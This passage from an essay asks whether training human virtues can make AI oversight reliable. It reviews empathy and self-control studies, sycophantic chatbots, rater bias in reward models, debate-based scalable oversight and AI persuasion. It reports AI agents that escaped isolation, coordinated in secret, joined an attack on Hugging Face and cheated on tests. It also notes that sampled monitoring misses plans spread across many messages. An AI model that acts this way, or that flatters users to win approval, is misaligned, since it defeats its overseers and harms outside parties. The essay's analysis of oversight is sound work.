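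None of the trials that Teding van Berkhout and Malouff pooled followed people for more than six months. *Categories of training to improve empathy* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) examined which gains last, using 110 studies. Training had a small effect on sharing other people's feelings and a moderate effect on understanding them, but neither effect lasted. It had a small lasting effect on people's motivation to care about others and a moderate lasting effect on empathic behaviour. The ability Wright most wants to teach seems to fade, but people may go on acting more considerately after it does. Courses that addressed the relationship between people did better than those that addressed only the trainee or only the trainee's view of the other person.

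A review by Howick and colleagues, summarised in *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations*, covered seven randomised trials of whether training practitioners in empathy helps their patients. The patients had problems such as chronic pain, anxiety and distress from cancer. Those with trained practitioners did better by 0.18 standard deviations, which gives such a patient about a 55% chance of doing better than a patient of an untrained practitioner. This is a real benefit from a cheap measure, but it is much smaller than the effect on the practitioners' own empathy scores, which suggests that much of what practitioners learn in training does not help their patients.

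The evidence for meditation, which Wright recommends, is more discouraging. *The limited prosocial effects of meditation* (Kreplin, Farias and Brazil, 2018) reviewed randomised trials with healthy adults. Meditation made people more compassionate and empathetic, but it had no effect on aggression, prejudice or how connected people felt to others. Compassion increased only in trials where the meditation teacher was also a co-author or the comparison group did nothing. Of these outcomes, prejudice is the closest to the tribalism that Wright hopes to reduce. His report that meditation helped him may still be accurate, since some people may benefit much more than the average.

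### Feeling for one person and neglecting the rest

The psychologist Paul Bloom doubts that more empathy would make us better, even if everyone could learn to feel it. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he compares felt empathy to a spotlight, because it makes us care about the person it falls on and overlook everyone else. It tends to fall on people who are close to us, attractive or similar to us. It also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people harmed, since nobody can feel a thousand times as sad about a thousand deaths as about one.

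Bloom describes an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues about a ten-year-old girl called Sheri Summers, who had a fatal illness and was waiting for treatment to ease her pain. Given the choice, about a third of participants moved her up the waiting list, ahead of children who had a stronger claim. When the researchers first asked people to imagine how Sheri felt, about three-quarters moved her up. Empathy for Sheri made people less fair to the other children, whom they had not heard about.

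This objection matters for AI because many of the people AI harms are out of sight. A radiologist who meets a patient with a headache will never meet the thousands whose scans a slowly deteriorating tool will misread next year. A developer who has just talked to a customer in great need of a product may release it too early out of sympathy.

Defenders of empathy can reply that Bloom attacks shared feeling, while Wright recommends understanding, or cognitive empathy. Bloom accepts this distinction but considers cognitive empathy morally neutral, because a torturer can use it too. He prefers "rational compassion", which combines concern for others' welfare with careful reasoning about how to help them.

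The reply therefore succeeds, but it makes teaching harder, because teachers would have to improve people's concern for those they will never meet as well as their understanding of others. Teaching that concern may be feasible, since Wu and colleagues found that gains in the motivation to care, though small, tend to last.

### Self-control

*Does self-control training improve self-control?* (Friese, Frankenbach and colleagues, 2017) uses a common definition of self-control as the ability to override inner responses, interrupt unwanted impulses and refrain from acting on them. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, records of everyday behaviour and laboratory tasks, such as keeping a hand in ice water for as long as possible.

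An influential theory holds that self-control works like a muscle. Using it tires it for a while, but regular exercise makes it stronger. The theory also treats self-control as a single capacity, so exercising it in one task should help with all others. For example, someone who practises brushing her teeth with her non-dominant hand should get better at sticking to a diet. If this were true, a few weeks of simple exercises could make radiologists, test drivers and presidents more disciplined, which would be very useful for AI safety.

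Early results seemed to support the theory. A 2010 analysis of nine studies found an average effect of 1.07 standard deviations, but three of them had unclear methods and reported effects of up to 8, which is hard to believe of any training. Friese and colleagues collected 33 studies, ten of them unpublished, with 2,616 participants, most of them students. The training typically lasted two weeks. The average effect was 0.30, which means a 58% chance that a trained person does better than an untrained one. Corrections for publication bias reduced the effect to between 0.13 and 0.24, or a 54% to 57% chance.

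Even these figures may be too high. The average effect was 0.37 in published studies and 0.13 in unpublished ones. Researchers connected with the muscle theory found an effect of 0.51, while others found 0.22. The effect was also smaller when the comparison group was given a task (0.23) than when it was not (0.43), though this difference could be due to chance. The effect on behaviour outside the laboratory was 0.23. In follow-up tests, half of them within ten days of the end of training, the effect was 0.18.

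*Does self-control improve with practice?* (Miles, Sheeran and colleagues, 2016) reports one of the more demanding tests, with six weeks of training and comparison groups both with and without tasks. Participants did the exercises diligently, but their self-control did not improve on any measure, in the laboratory or in daily life. Together, the studies give little reason to think that such exercises would have kept the Uber operator's eyes on the road.

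Teaching people strategies looks more promising than exercising their willpower. Friese and colleagues cite an analysis of programmes that taught self-control skills to children and adolescents. The programmes improved self-control (effect size 0.32) and reduced delinquency (0.27), which matters outside a laboratory. One such skill is to think about a tempting object in a way that makes it less tempting. For adults, the best strategy is often to avoid the temptation. A test driver who leaves her phone at home, for example, needs self-control only once, before her shift starts.

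### Do people who study ethics behave better?

Defenders of character might hope that a lifetime of moral reflection does more than short courses in empathy and self-control. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (2014), which compared ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other departments. They asked about topics such as voting, donating to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother, and checked some of the answers against observed behaviour.

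Ethicists had stricter opinions on some questions but did not behave noticeably better. For example, 60% of ethicists thought that regularly eating mammal meat was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the non-philosophers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Schönegger and Wagner (2019) repeated the survey in German-speaking countries and again found that ethicists behaved no better in most respects, although the ethicists there reported eating less meat.

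These results are evidence against the hope that people who reason more about morality will automatically act better. They are much weaker evidence against Vallor's proposal, because universities hire ethicists for the quality of their arguments and do not ask them to spend years practising virtues such as patience. An Aristotelian would not expect someone to become braver just by reading about courage.

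Ethics teaching can also change a specific behaviour. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 university students to read about and discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Campus restaurant receipts showed that the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had discussed meat, and stayed at 52% in the other group. One class on a specific choice seems to have had more effect than the ethicists' careers would lead us to expect. A class for radiologists about when to doubt a scan tool might similarly do more good than a general course in virtue.

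### The situationist objection

Some philosophers think that teaching character is a mistake because hardly anybody has the kind of character that virtue ethics describes. Their view, situationism, holds that circumstances explain behaviour better than stable traits do. Gilbert Harman argued for it in a 1999 article, and John Doris at greater length in *Lack of Character* (2002). Both relied on experiments in which small changes in circumstances had large effects on behaviour.

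In 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson asked 40 students at a Princeton seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Among the students who believed they had time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. Some of the students were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, which is about helping an injured stranger by the roadside, but the topic made no significant difference. The students' religious outlook did not predict who would stop either.

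In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, which he began publishing in 1963, a man in a laboratory coat told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for each mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake, but most participants did not know this. In the first published version, 26 of 40 men continued to the maximum of 450 volts. In a later version, two actors posing as fellow participants refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 men continued to the end.

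Situationists conclude from these results that most people are not compassionate in the traditional sense. A compassionate person would help someone in obvious distress unless they had a serious reason not to. Being a few minutes late for a talk is not a serious reason, yet it stopped most students from helping. Doris allows that people have narrower traits. Someone may reliably tell the truth to friends but not to the tax office. But he thinks we should spend less effort on improving our character and more on choosing our situations. For example, a married man who feels drawn to a colleague should decline her invitation to dinner instead of trusting himself to stay faithful.

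If this is right, a hospital that wants radiologists to question a scan tool should give them enough time for each scan and worry less about whether they are conscientious. The third premise would fail because training would have no general capacity to strengthen.

The experiments do not quite support such a strong conclusion. Darley and Batson's sample was so small that the 10% who helped when they were late were one student. Some of Milgram's participants later said they had doubted the shocks were real. The psychologists David Funder and Daniel Ozer (1983) converted the effects of circumstances in several famous experiments, including the effect of the seminary students' hurry, into correlations of about 0.4. This is only slightly higher than the 0.3 that critics often give as the limit for how well a trait predicts behaviour in a single situation. Both the person and the situation seem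 to matter, and neither predicts behaviour very well alone.

### What the replies to situationism cost

Philosophers sympathetic to virtue have several good replies, but each makes virtue less useful as a protection against AI.

In *The Character Gap* (2018), Christian Miller argues that most people are neither virtuous nor vicious but have mixed characters, with tendencies to help in some circumstances and to do harm in others. Virtue ethics, including Aristotle's, is consistent with this view and with the finding that few seminary students stopped to help, because it describes the character people should aim for and doesn't assume that most of them have achieved it.

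But if virtue is rare, it can't protect a whole population. If one person in twenty were wise and self-controlled enough to resist a confident machine, a hospital with 40 radiologists would have about two such people, and most patients would get someone else. Chatbot users, whom nobody selects, would be no better off. Rare virtue could still protect us if only a few posts mattered and we could fill them with the right people. To do that, we would need a good way of recognising virtue, but the wisdom questionnaires are too unstable, and Uber's award for professionalism did not predict which of its operators would watch television.

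Julia Annas compares virtue to a practical skill, such as playing the piano. In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), she argues that a virtuous person understands the reasons for what she does, can apply them to new cases and keeps trying to improve, rather than just repeating a habit. The seminary students may have been beginners at virtue, and beginners' mistakes don't show that nobody can master a skill.

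Annas's reply also explains why training has achieved so little. Twelve hours of lessons would not make anyone a pianist, so the modest results of twelve-hour courses do not show that virtue is unteachable. But skills take years to learn, which casts doubt on the words "soon enough" in the third premise. Skills also require feedback, and although a pianist can hear her own mistakes, a radiologist may never find out about hers. A patient father may still be a hasty overseer, because skill in one activity may not carry over to another.

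Rachana Kamtekar (2004) argues that situationists misunderstand character. They look for isolated tendencies to behave in a standard way, such as stopping for strangers, while the ancient philosophers thought of character as the way a person reasons about everything she cares about. A student who hurried past the man in the doorway may have been torn between helping him and keeping a promise to the waiting experimenter. If so, he weighed two obligations badly, which doesn't show that he has no character.

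This is plausible, but an overseer is nearly always in that student's position. She has a patient to protect and a manager who expects her to finish the queue. If decent people in a hurry tend to give too much weight to whoever is waiting for them, hospitals that rely on decency also need to limit the time pressure on their overseers.

Other defenders say that character shows only across many situations. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to lie, cheat and steal. A child's honesty on one kind of test only weakly predicted her honesty on another, with an average correlation of about 0.23. The psychologist Seymour Epstein later pointed out that a single action is a poor measure of a person, just as a single exam question is a poor measure of a student, and that the average over many actions is far more stable.

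If behaviour in any two situations has a correlation of *r*, a standard formula gives the correlation between the average over *k* situations and the average over another *k* as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.23, the correlation rises to 0.60 for averages over 5 situations, 0.75 for 10 and 0.94 for 50. So people do have stable characters, in the sense that some are reliably more honest than others in the long run.

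This is useful to a hospital, because a department of conscientious radiologists will do better over a year of ordinary scans than a department of careless ones. But when a single decision could cause a disaster, the relevant figure is still 0.23, because averaging over many decisions doesn't make any one of them easier to predict. For example, a test driver who has been careful on 73 trips may well look at her phone on the next.

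In Milgram's experiments, the same kind of men who obeyed when they were alone mostly refused when they saw two others refuse. An organisation that makes it easy to object may therefore get courageous behaviour from people who are not especially brave.

### What AI does to character

If AI weakens people's moral skills, training has to make up for that loss as well as improve people enough. Vallor's 2015 article on moral deskilling gives a reason to expect such a loss, since people get less moral practice as machines take over the situations in which they would have practised.

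In *Technology and the Virtues*, Vallor discusses robots that fight wars or care for the elderly. According to the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she follows the Confucian philosopher Mengzi in arguing that there are troubles "a good human being will not avoid". A woman who looks after her ageing father learns patience by answering the same question for the tenth time. If a robot answers him instead, he may be perfectly comfortable, but she loses that chance to learn patience.

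This argument is a reasonable prediction that still needs evidence, and it is easy to exaggerate. Caring for a parent can also leave people exhausted and resentful, and a daughter who gets some help from a robot might be kinder in the hours she spends with her father. Vallor herself thinks technology could improve moral skills if people designed it for that purpose. Moral deskilling is also much harder to measure than a doctor's loss of professional skill. Researchers can count the growths that doctors find in a colonoscopy, but they have no agreed way to count the times someone should have been patient.

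Recent experiments on flattery provide some related evidence. Chatbots are often sycophantic, meaning they agree with users and approve of their actions even when they shouldn't. Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 AI models and found that they approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

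Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI's response to it. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some got a flattering AI and others got one less likely to take their side. Those with the flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

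Courses in wise reasoning try to teach people to see a quarrel from outside, as Grossmann's diary writers learned to do. The flattering chatbot weakened this skill by making users more convinced of their own side. The experiment measured what people intended to do after a brief exchange, so it doesn't show that they treated anyone worse or that their character changed. But many people consult chatbots every day, and if virtue comes from repeated practice, being told often that they were right could form a habit too.

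Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect on political opinions in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with flattering chatbots made participants more extreme in their views and more certain of them. The conversations also made participants think more highly of their own intelligence and empathy. This is a problem for tests that ask people how empathetic they are, because a flattering chatbot might raise their scores while making them less open to others.

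Chatbots that disagreed with participants had the opposite effect, making their views less extreme and less certain. Developers could therefore build AI systems that support humility instead of undermining it. But participants preferred the flattering chatbots and thought they were unbiased, while they saw the disagreeable ones as biased. Users would therefore already need some humility to choose the disagreeable chatbots that could teach them more.

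## Oversight of systems that act faster or argue better than people

The experiments on students, pilots and doctors gave people a manageable number of outputs and usually some way to check them. Overseers of newer AI systems may have neither. A system can act before they can react, produce more than they can read, such as a thousand messages a minute, do work whose quality they cannot judge, or persuade them to accept a mistake. All four limits threaten the second premise because they can prevent even a wise, empathetic and self-controlled person from noticing harm or stopping it.

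### Too fast and too much

Suppose a hospital's AI agent starts closing unread scans by mistake, one every second. A radiologist who needs five seconds to notice and ten more to reach the stop button loses 15 scans. If she were calmer and more alert, she might lose ten. If the hospital delayed each closure by an hour, she could reverse all of them. That delay does little harm for scans that nobody was about to read, but a car can't wait an hour to brake, so its driver can only adjust the settings beforehand.

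A delay does not help if there is too much to read. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another, but the agents found a way to communicate. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One person spending 30 seconds on each would need about 583 hours, or almost 15 working weeks, to read them all.

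Fifteen people could do it in a week, but each would see only a fifteenth of the messages, and a plan spread across many conversations might look harmless to all of them. One person could instead read a random 1% of the messages in under six hours. If 300 messages revealed the plan, she would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If only five did, her chance would be about 5%. Random sampling can therefore catch widespread problems but will probably miss rare ones, however serious.

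A conscientious overseer would read more messages than a lazy one, but she could not read all 70,000 in time to intervene. She would have to depend on software to pick out the suspicious ones, and she would never see a message that it wrongly treated as harmless.

### Ratings that become part of the system

Even an overseer with plenty of time and only one output to read may not know whether it is correct. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) warns that as AI models become more expert than their supervisors, people may be unable to judge whether the models' actions are safe.

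This matters long before a hospital buys a system, because developers use human judgements to train it. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same question and choose the one they think is better. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. They then adjust the original model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

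A small bias in the ratings can have a large effect on the finished system. Suppose raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one 60% of the time. If the confident answer has score *a* and the hesitant one has score *b*, a standard formula gives the chance that raters prefer the confident answer as 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)). A 60% preference therefore means the confident answer's score is only about 0.4 higher. But training that only maximised the score would produce the confident answer every time. Developers usually limit how far training can change the model, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

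*AI Finds A Way* describes this as shifting the target of optimisation to the evaluator. The system gets better at whatever earns approval, whether or not it is correct. One likely result is chatbots that flatter their users.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write that the person at the end of this process is "fast becoming the weak link". AI outputs are getting longer and more complex, and raters working under time pressure make mistakes that training then builds into the system. Raters' character matters because a rater who lazily picks the longer answer can affect everyone who later uses the model. But even an honest and patient rater can't judge a mathematical proof that she can't follow.

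Developers can use AI instead of people to produce the ratings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that human ratings are expensive, but AI ratings can be brittle or exploitable.

### Combining human and AI judgement

People and AI could make up for each other's weaknesses if they made different mistakes. Shi and colleagues tested this on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers and took the most common answer among three people as the human answer. People working without AI help were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3%.

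On 12.7% of the questions, people were right and the model was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%. People's mistakes also overlapped less with a model's than two different models' mistakes did with each other. This is a good reason to keep people involved even when they are no more accurate than the AI, although it doesn't depend on their virtue.

Shi and colleagues found no reliable way to get this benefit. They tried many automatic methods of choosing between the human answer and the AI's, mostly by comparing how confident each was. Even when they picked the best method for each setting after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone.

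AI assistance made raters less likely to answer correctly when the model's own answer was wrong, which is the part of the job that matters most for oversight. When raters saw up to three possible answers from the model, with short reasons for each, accuracy in these cases fell from 36.7% without assistance to 20.6%. When a different model split the task into parts and filled in the parts it was confident about, accuracy in these cases fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy hardly changed with either kind of assistance, because assisted raters did better when the model was right.

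When detailed plans were unsafe, people gave the right answer 89.7% of the time without assistance, and 81.2% and 84.9% of the time with the two kinds of assistance. This resembles automation bias, but Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons do not prove the assistance caused the differences. They also chose tasks on which AI models often failed, so people would probably have less to correct in ordinary use.

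The results were better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which studied the review of court files in debt cases. A default judgment is a decision against someone who has not responded to a claim. Reviewers have to check details such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. The AI assistant alone did better than unaided people, and people working with it did better still. They sometimes relied on it too much, but they caught most of its mistakes.

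The task may explain the difference, because a reviewer can check a doubtful address against the file, but a rater may have no way to check whether a model is telling the truth. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the AI's verdict.

### Losing the argument

Overseers often talk to the systems they oversee. They might ask an agent why it closed a case, and it might give a persuasive but false answer.

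*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

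The human persuaders had strong incentives and, in some cases, a lot of preparation. They included the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and fundraisers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. There were also 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI changed people's opinions more than every group did:

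| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place. They did not become significantly more persuasive. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI by about 21 pence.

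The AI seems to have won by giving people more information. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to about 12. Among the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims were more persuasive.

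Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people whose partner had made more false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied. This should worry overseers who pride themselves on sensing dishonesty. Open-mindedness may not protect them either, since someone who gives every argument a fair hearing will also consider the false ones.

These experiments did not test oversight directly. The participants were not looking for errors, and nobody told them whether they were talking to an AI. A trained overseer might be more suspicious, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. The conversations were also text-only and between strangers, so a colleague the overseer trusts might still persuade her more than an AI would.

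Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about elections but less so about oversight, because a manager who approves a payment straight after talking to an AI has already sent the money by the time she changes her mind.

Character still helps against cruder pressure, and it may have helped the maintainer who refused malicious code. But resisting someone who insists is different from seeing through an argument that seems sound. An organisation could help by limiting the length of an AI's replies, though the slowed-down AI still did as well as coached championship debaters. It could also give the decision to a second person who has seen the evidence but has not talked to the AI.

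### Scalable oversight

Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to let people supervise AI work they could not check unaided. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) outlines the main ideas. An AI critic can point out possible errors in another AI's work. Software can split a hard task into easier parts that a person can check. Two AIs can also argue for opposing answers while a person judges the debate, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors.

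*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on debate with 507 people. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological subject that few people know well. About half started with a mistaken belief about the subject. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger planes never existed is more likely to believe that American policy on them in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research and not with an existing market.

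Two copies of an AI model then each argued for one of the two statements, in three short turns. Before the debate, 41.3% of the judges chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. In a comparison condition, a single AI argued for one statement, sometimes the false one, and the judge could question it. Accuracy there went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, but the judges became more confident.

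This is encouraging, since the comparison condition is closer to how most people use chatbots. But guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, so 57.6% is far too low for a hospital or a bank. Debate mainly seems to have corrected misconceptions. The questions were also simple compared with the long technical work that scalable oversight is meant for, and no outside experts had verified the statements.

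Debate did not reliably improve accuracy when weaker AI models replaced the human judges. It raised one model's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while another's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance. Most of the other models showed no clear gain when they judged without being told to hold a particular belief. The models often knew the answers beforehand, so their high scores are weak evidence of how well they would judge questions they could not answer themselves.

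Every method may also become less reliable as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a study by Engels and colleagues of four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. For a given gap in ability, the overseer succeeded most often in the debate game, but it succeeded less often in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

### What these methods ask of the person

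*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that debate demands too much of the judge. It proposes having AIs work together to reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. On this view, as AI outgrows human understanding, good oversight will depend less on how closely the judge looks and more on how well the process is designed.

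That is probably right when a disagreement comes down to a checkable fact, but some disagreements do not. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether a different AI agent is scheming. Software can split the larger task into parts, but a part like this still requires judgement, and experts may disagree about it. Splitting the task is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of AI safety research.

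The person therefore still needs practical wisdom to decide how much each piece of evidence should count, and she has to consider how the pieces fit together. If she treats several results as independent when they share the same flaw, she will be too confident in her conclusion, even if she judged each one sensibly.

Humility can help a judge recognise when a question is too hard for her. In the debate experiments, 61.3% of all the judgements that Carro and colleagues pooled were correct, compared with 74.0% of those in which people rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. An organisation could therefore act on the confident judgements and send the doubtful ones to someone else. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy after the debate was 65.3%, the highest of any method they tried with people. Both uses depend on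 people being honest about their doubts, since an overconfident judge's votes would count for more than her accuracy justifies.

But a humble judge may still not know the right answer. A quarter of the judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 were wrong, so people cannot always tell when they know too little to judge. Judges who were less confident before the debate seemed to learn slightly more from it, but this difference could be due to chance.

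### When AI agents reached outside systems

About 700 of the OpenAI agents that exchanged 70,000 messages also took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside platform where people share AI models. The Greek news site Newsbeast reports in *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* that similar incidents involved models from Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

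Nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack. The company writes in a report, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". A security specialist quoted in the same article thinks the researchers triggered the incident by giving the agents about 200 impossible tasks. According to Newsbeast, METR found that the researchers had assigned these tasks by mistake.

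This limits the first premise. People chose to build the agents, set the tasks and run the test. But better purposes would not have helped, because the researchers were trying to measure what the agents could do, which a responsible company ought to know.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, an expert who investigated the incident for METR, lists five things that she was "very wrong about going in". For example, she had assumed that a few agents had got out separately or that the test had involved several agents working together. In fact, hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated had formed large teams. She showed humility in admitting her mistakes, but she could discover them only because OpenAI let the investigators examine what had happened.

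The incident also shows the limits of technical safety measures. OpenAI had not given the agents internet access or a way to communicate, but they obtained both. It would have been as mistaken to trust only engineering as to trust only good intentions. The failure also began partly with human error in setting up the test.

More careful people might have prevented that mistake. Even at an hour per task, checking whether 200 tasks were possible would take 200 hours, about a third of the time needed to read the agents' messages. Before a test starts, nobody has to react within seconds or resist an AI's arguments, so a conscientious person can do more good by checking the set-up than by watching the system run. But checking the tasks might not have been enough. Newsbeast reports that OpenAI's agents also cheated in tests unrelated to cybersecurity, which led Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research,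 a group that studies AI agents, to suspect that the problem has a deeper cause.

OpenAI's planned changes support the claim that technical safeguards and human judgement complement each other. According to TechCentral.ie, the company will restrict internet access further, isolate agents more strictly and invest more in monitoring their reasoning. It will also escalate alerts faster and pause some activities when its staff cannot quickly work out what an alert means. Monitoring can pick out a few messages from thousands, which even a very patient person could not do alone. But the pause works only if the person on duty admits she doesn't understand the alert and is willing to interrupt expensive work.

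## Why good individuals may still produce a dangerous outcome

The fourth premise is that the overall outcome is safe if enough individuals are wise, empathetic and self-controlled. This can be false even when everyone means well. An engineer who is willing to interrupt expensive work can stop her own company's test but not a rival's. In a race, people do something they all consider dangerous because they expect others to do it anyway. In the unilateralist's curse, people disagree about whether something is dangerous, and whoever thinks it is safe goes ahead.

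### A race that nobody wants

Suppose two companies, A and B, are developing powerful AI. Each can slow down to work on safety or keep racing. The table lists each outcome's value to A, then to B, on an invented scale where higher is better.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both companies would rather slow down together than race each other, because a race makes a disaster more likely and a disaster would hurt them both. If B slows down, A gets 4 by slowing down too and 5 by racing, because racing lets it take B's customers. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing down and 3 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 3 each, when they could have had 4 each by slowing down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

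Trust alone doesn't help these companies, since A would race even if it were certain that B would slow down. Concern for others helps more. Suppose each company values the other's result as much as its own, so both want the highest total. The total is 8 if both slow down, 6 if both race and 5 if only one races. A will now slow down if it expects B to do the same.

But if A expects B to race, it will still race, because 6 is more than 5. Two caring companies can therefore end up in a race that neither wants if each expects the other to race. If *q* is the chance that B slows down, A can expect a total of 5 + 3*q* from slowing down and 6 − *q* from racing, so it should slow down only if *q* is more than 25%.

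That condition is harder to meet when there are more companies. Suppose A has five rivals, one racer is enough to spoil the result, and A will still slow down only if it sees at least a 25% chance that everyone else will too. If A is 70% confident that each rival will slow down, and they decide independently, the chance that all five do is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. A will therefore race, even though it thinks each rival will probably slow down.

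These results depend on the assumption that one company racing alone is worse than two racing together. If one racing alone were better, say with a total of 7 instead of 5, a caring company would slow down no matter what its rival did. So a conscientious developer has to ask whether the world would be safer without her company in the race.

Many safety researchers seem to think that stopping their work would not make AI safer. The Associated Press article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) quotes Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic. He writes that many safety researchers want to do what is right but feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence". They expect less conscientious people to take their place if they stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends Anthropic's existence in a similar way,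 arguing that a careful company can make the whole industry safer.

People at a particular company may be right that they are more careful than their rivals. But the belief is convenient, because it lets conscientious people continue with interesting and well-paid work. People at every company can also believe it, and they cannot all be right.

### When the most optimistic person decides

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, describe a problem that arises without any competition. They show that when several people can each take a step that would greatly affect the others, and each relies on her own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best for everyone, even if all of them care only about the common good. Schubert (2022) gives the example of introducing rabbits to Australia. Other examples are leaking information about weapons and, potentially,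 a single country using geoengineering to cool the climate.

People's judgements vary, so even if most people see that a step is harmful, one person who doesn't may still take it. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions. The winner is the bidder who valued the item most highly, so she may well have paid too much. Similarly, if several developers could release a dangerous model, the one who releases it will probably be the one who most underestimated the danger.

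Suppose each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding to act. The chance that one person refrains is 1 − *p*. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that somebody acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The table gives this chance for different values.

| Number of people | *p* = 5% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
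| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |

Better judgement helps a great deal when the number of people stays the same. If ten people become five times less likely to make the mistake, the chance that somebody makes it falls from 40% to about 10%. But if the technology then becomes cheap enough for a hundred people to use, the chance rises to 63%. Everyone would have to become a further ten times less likely to make the mistake to bring the chance back to about 10%, and the price of computing can fall much faster than schools can improve people's judgement.

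Effective Altruism Concepts' *unilateralists curse* attributes the problem to the chance that each additional person will misjudge the situation. The formula assumes that people decide independently, but AI developers are not fully independent, because they read the same research, hire one another's staff and run similar tests. If ten developers always made the same judgement, the chance that somebody acted would be 5% instead of 40%, but if one made the mistake, all ten would. Developers can also influence one another. If one company releases a model and nothing terrible happens in the first week, the others may conclude too quickly that their own models are safe.

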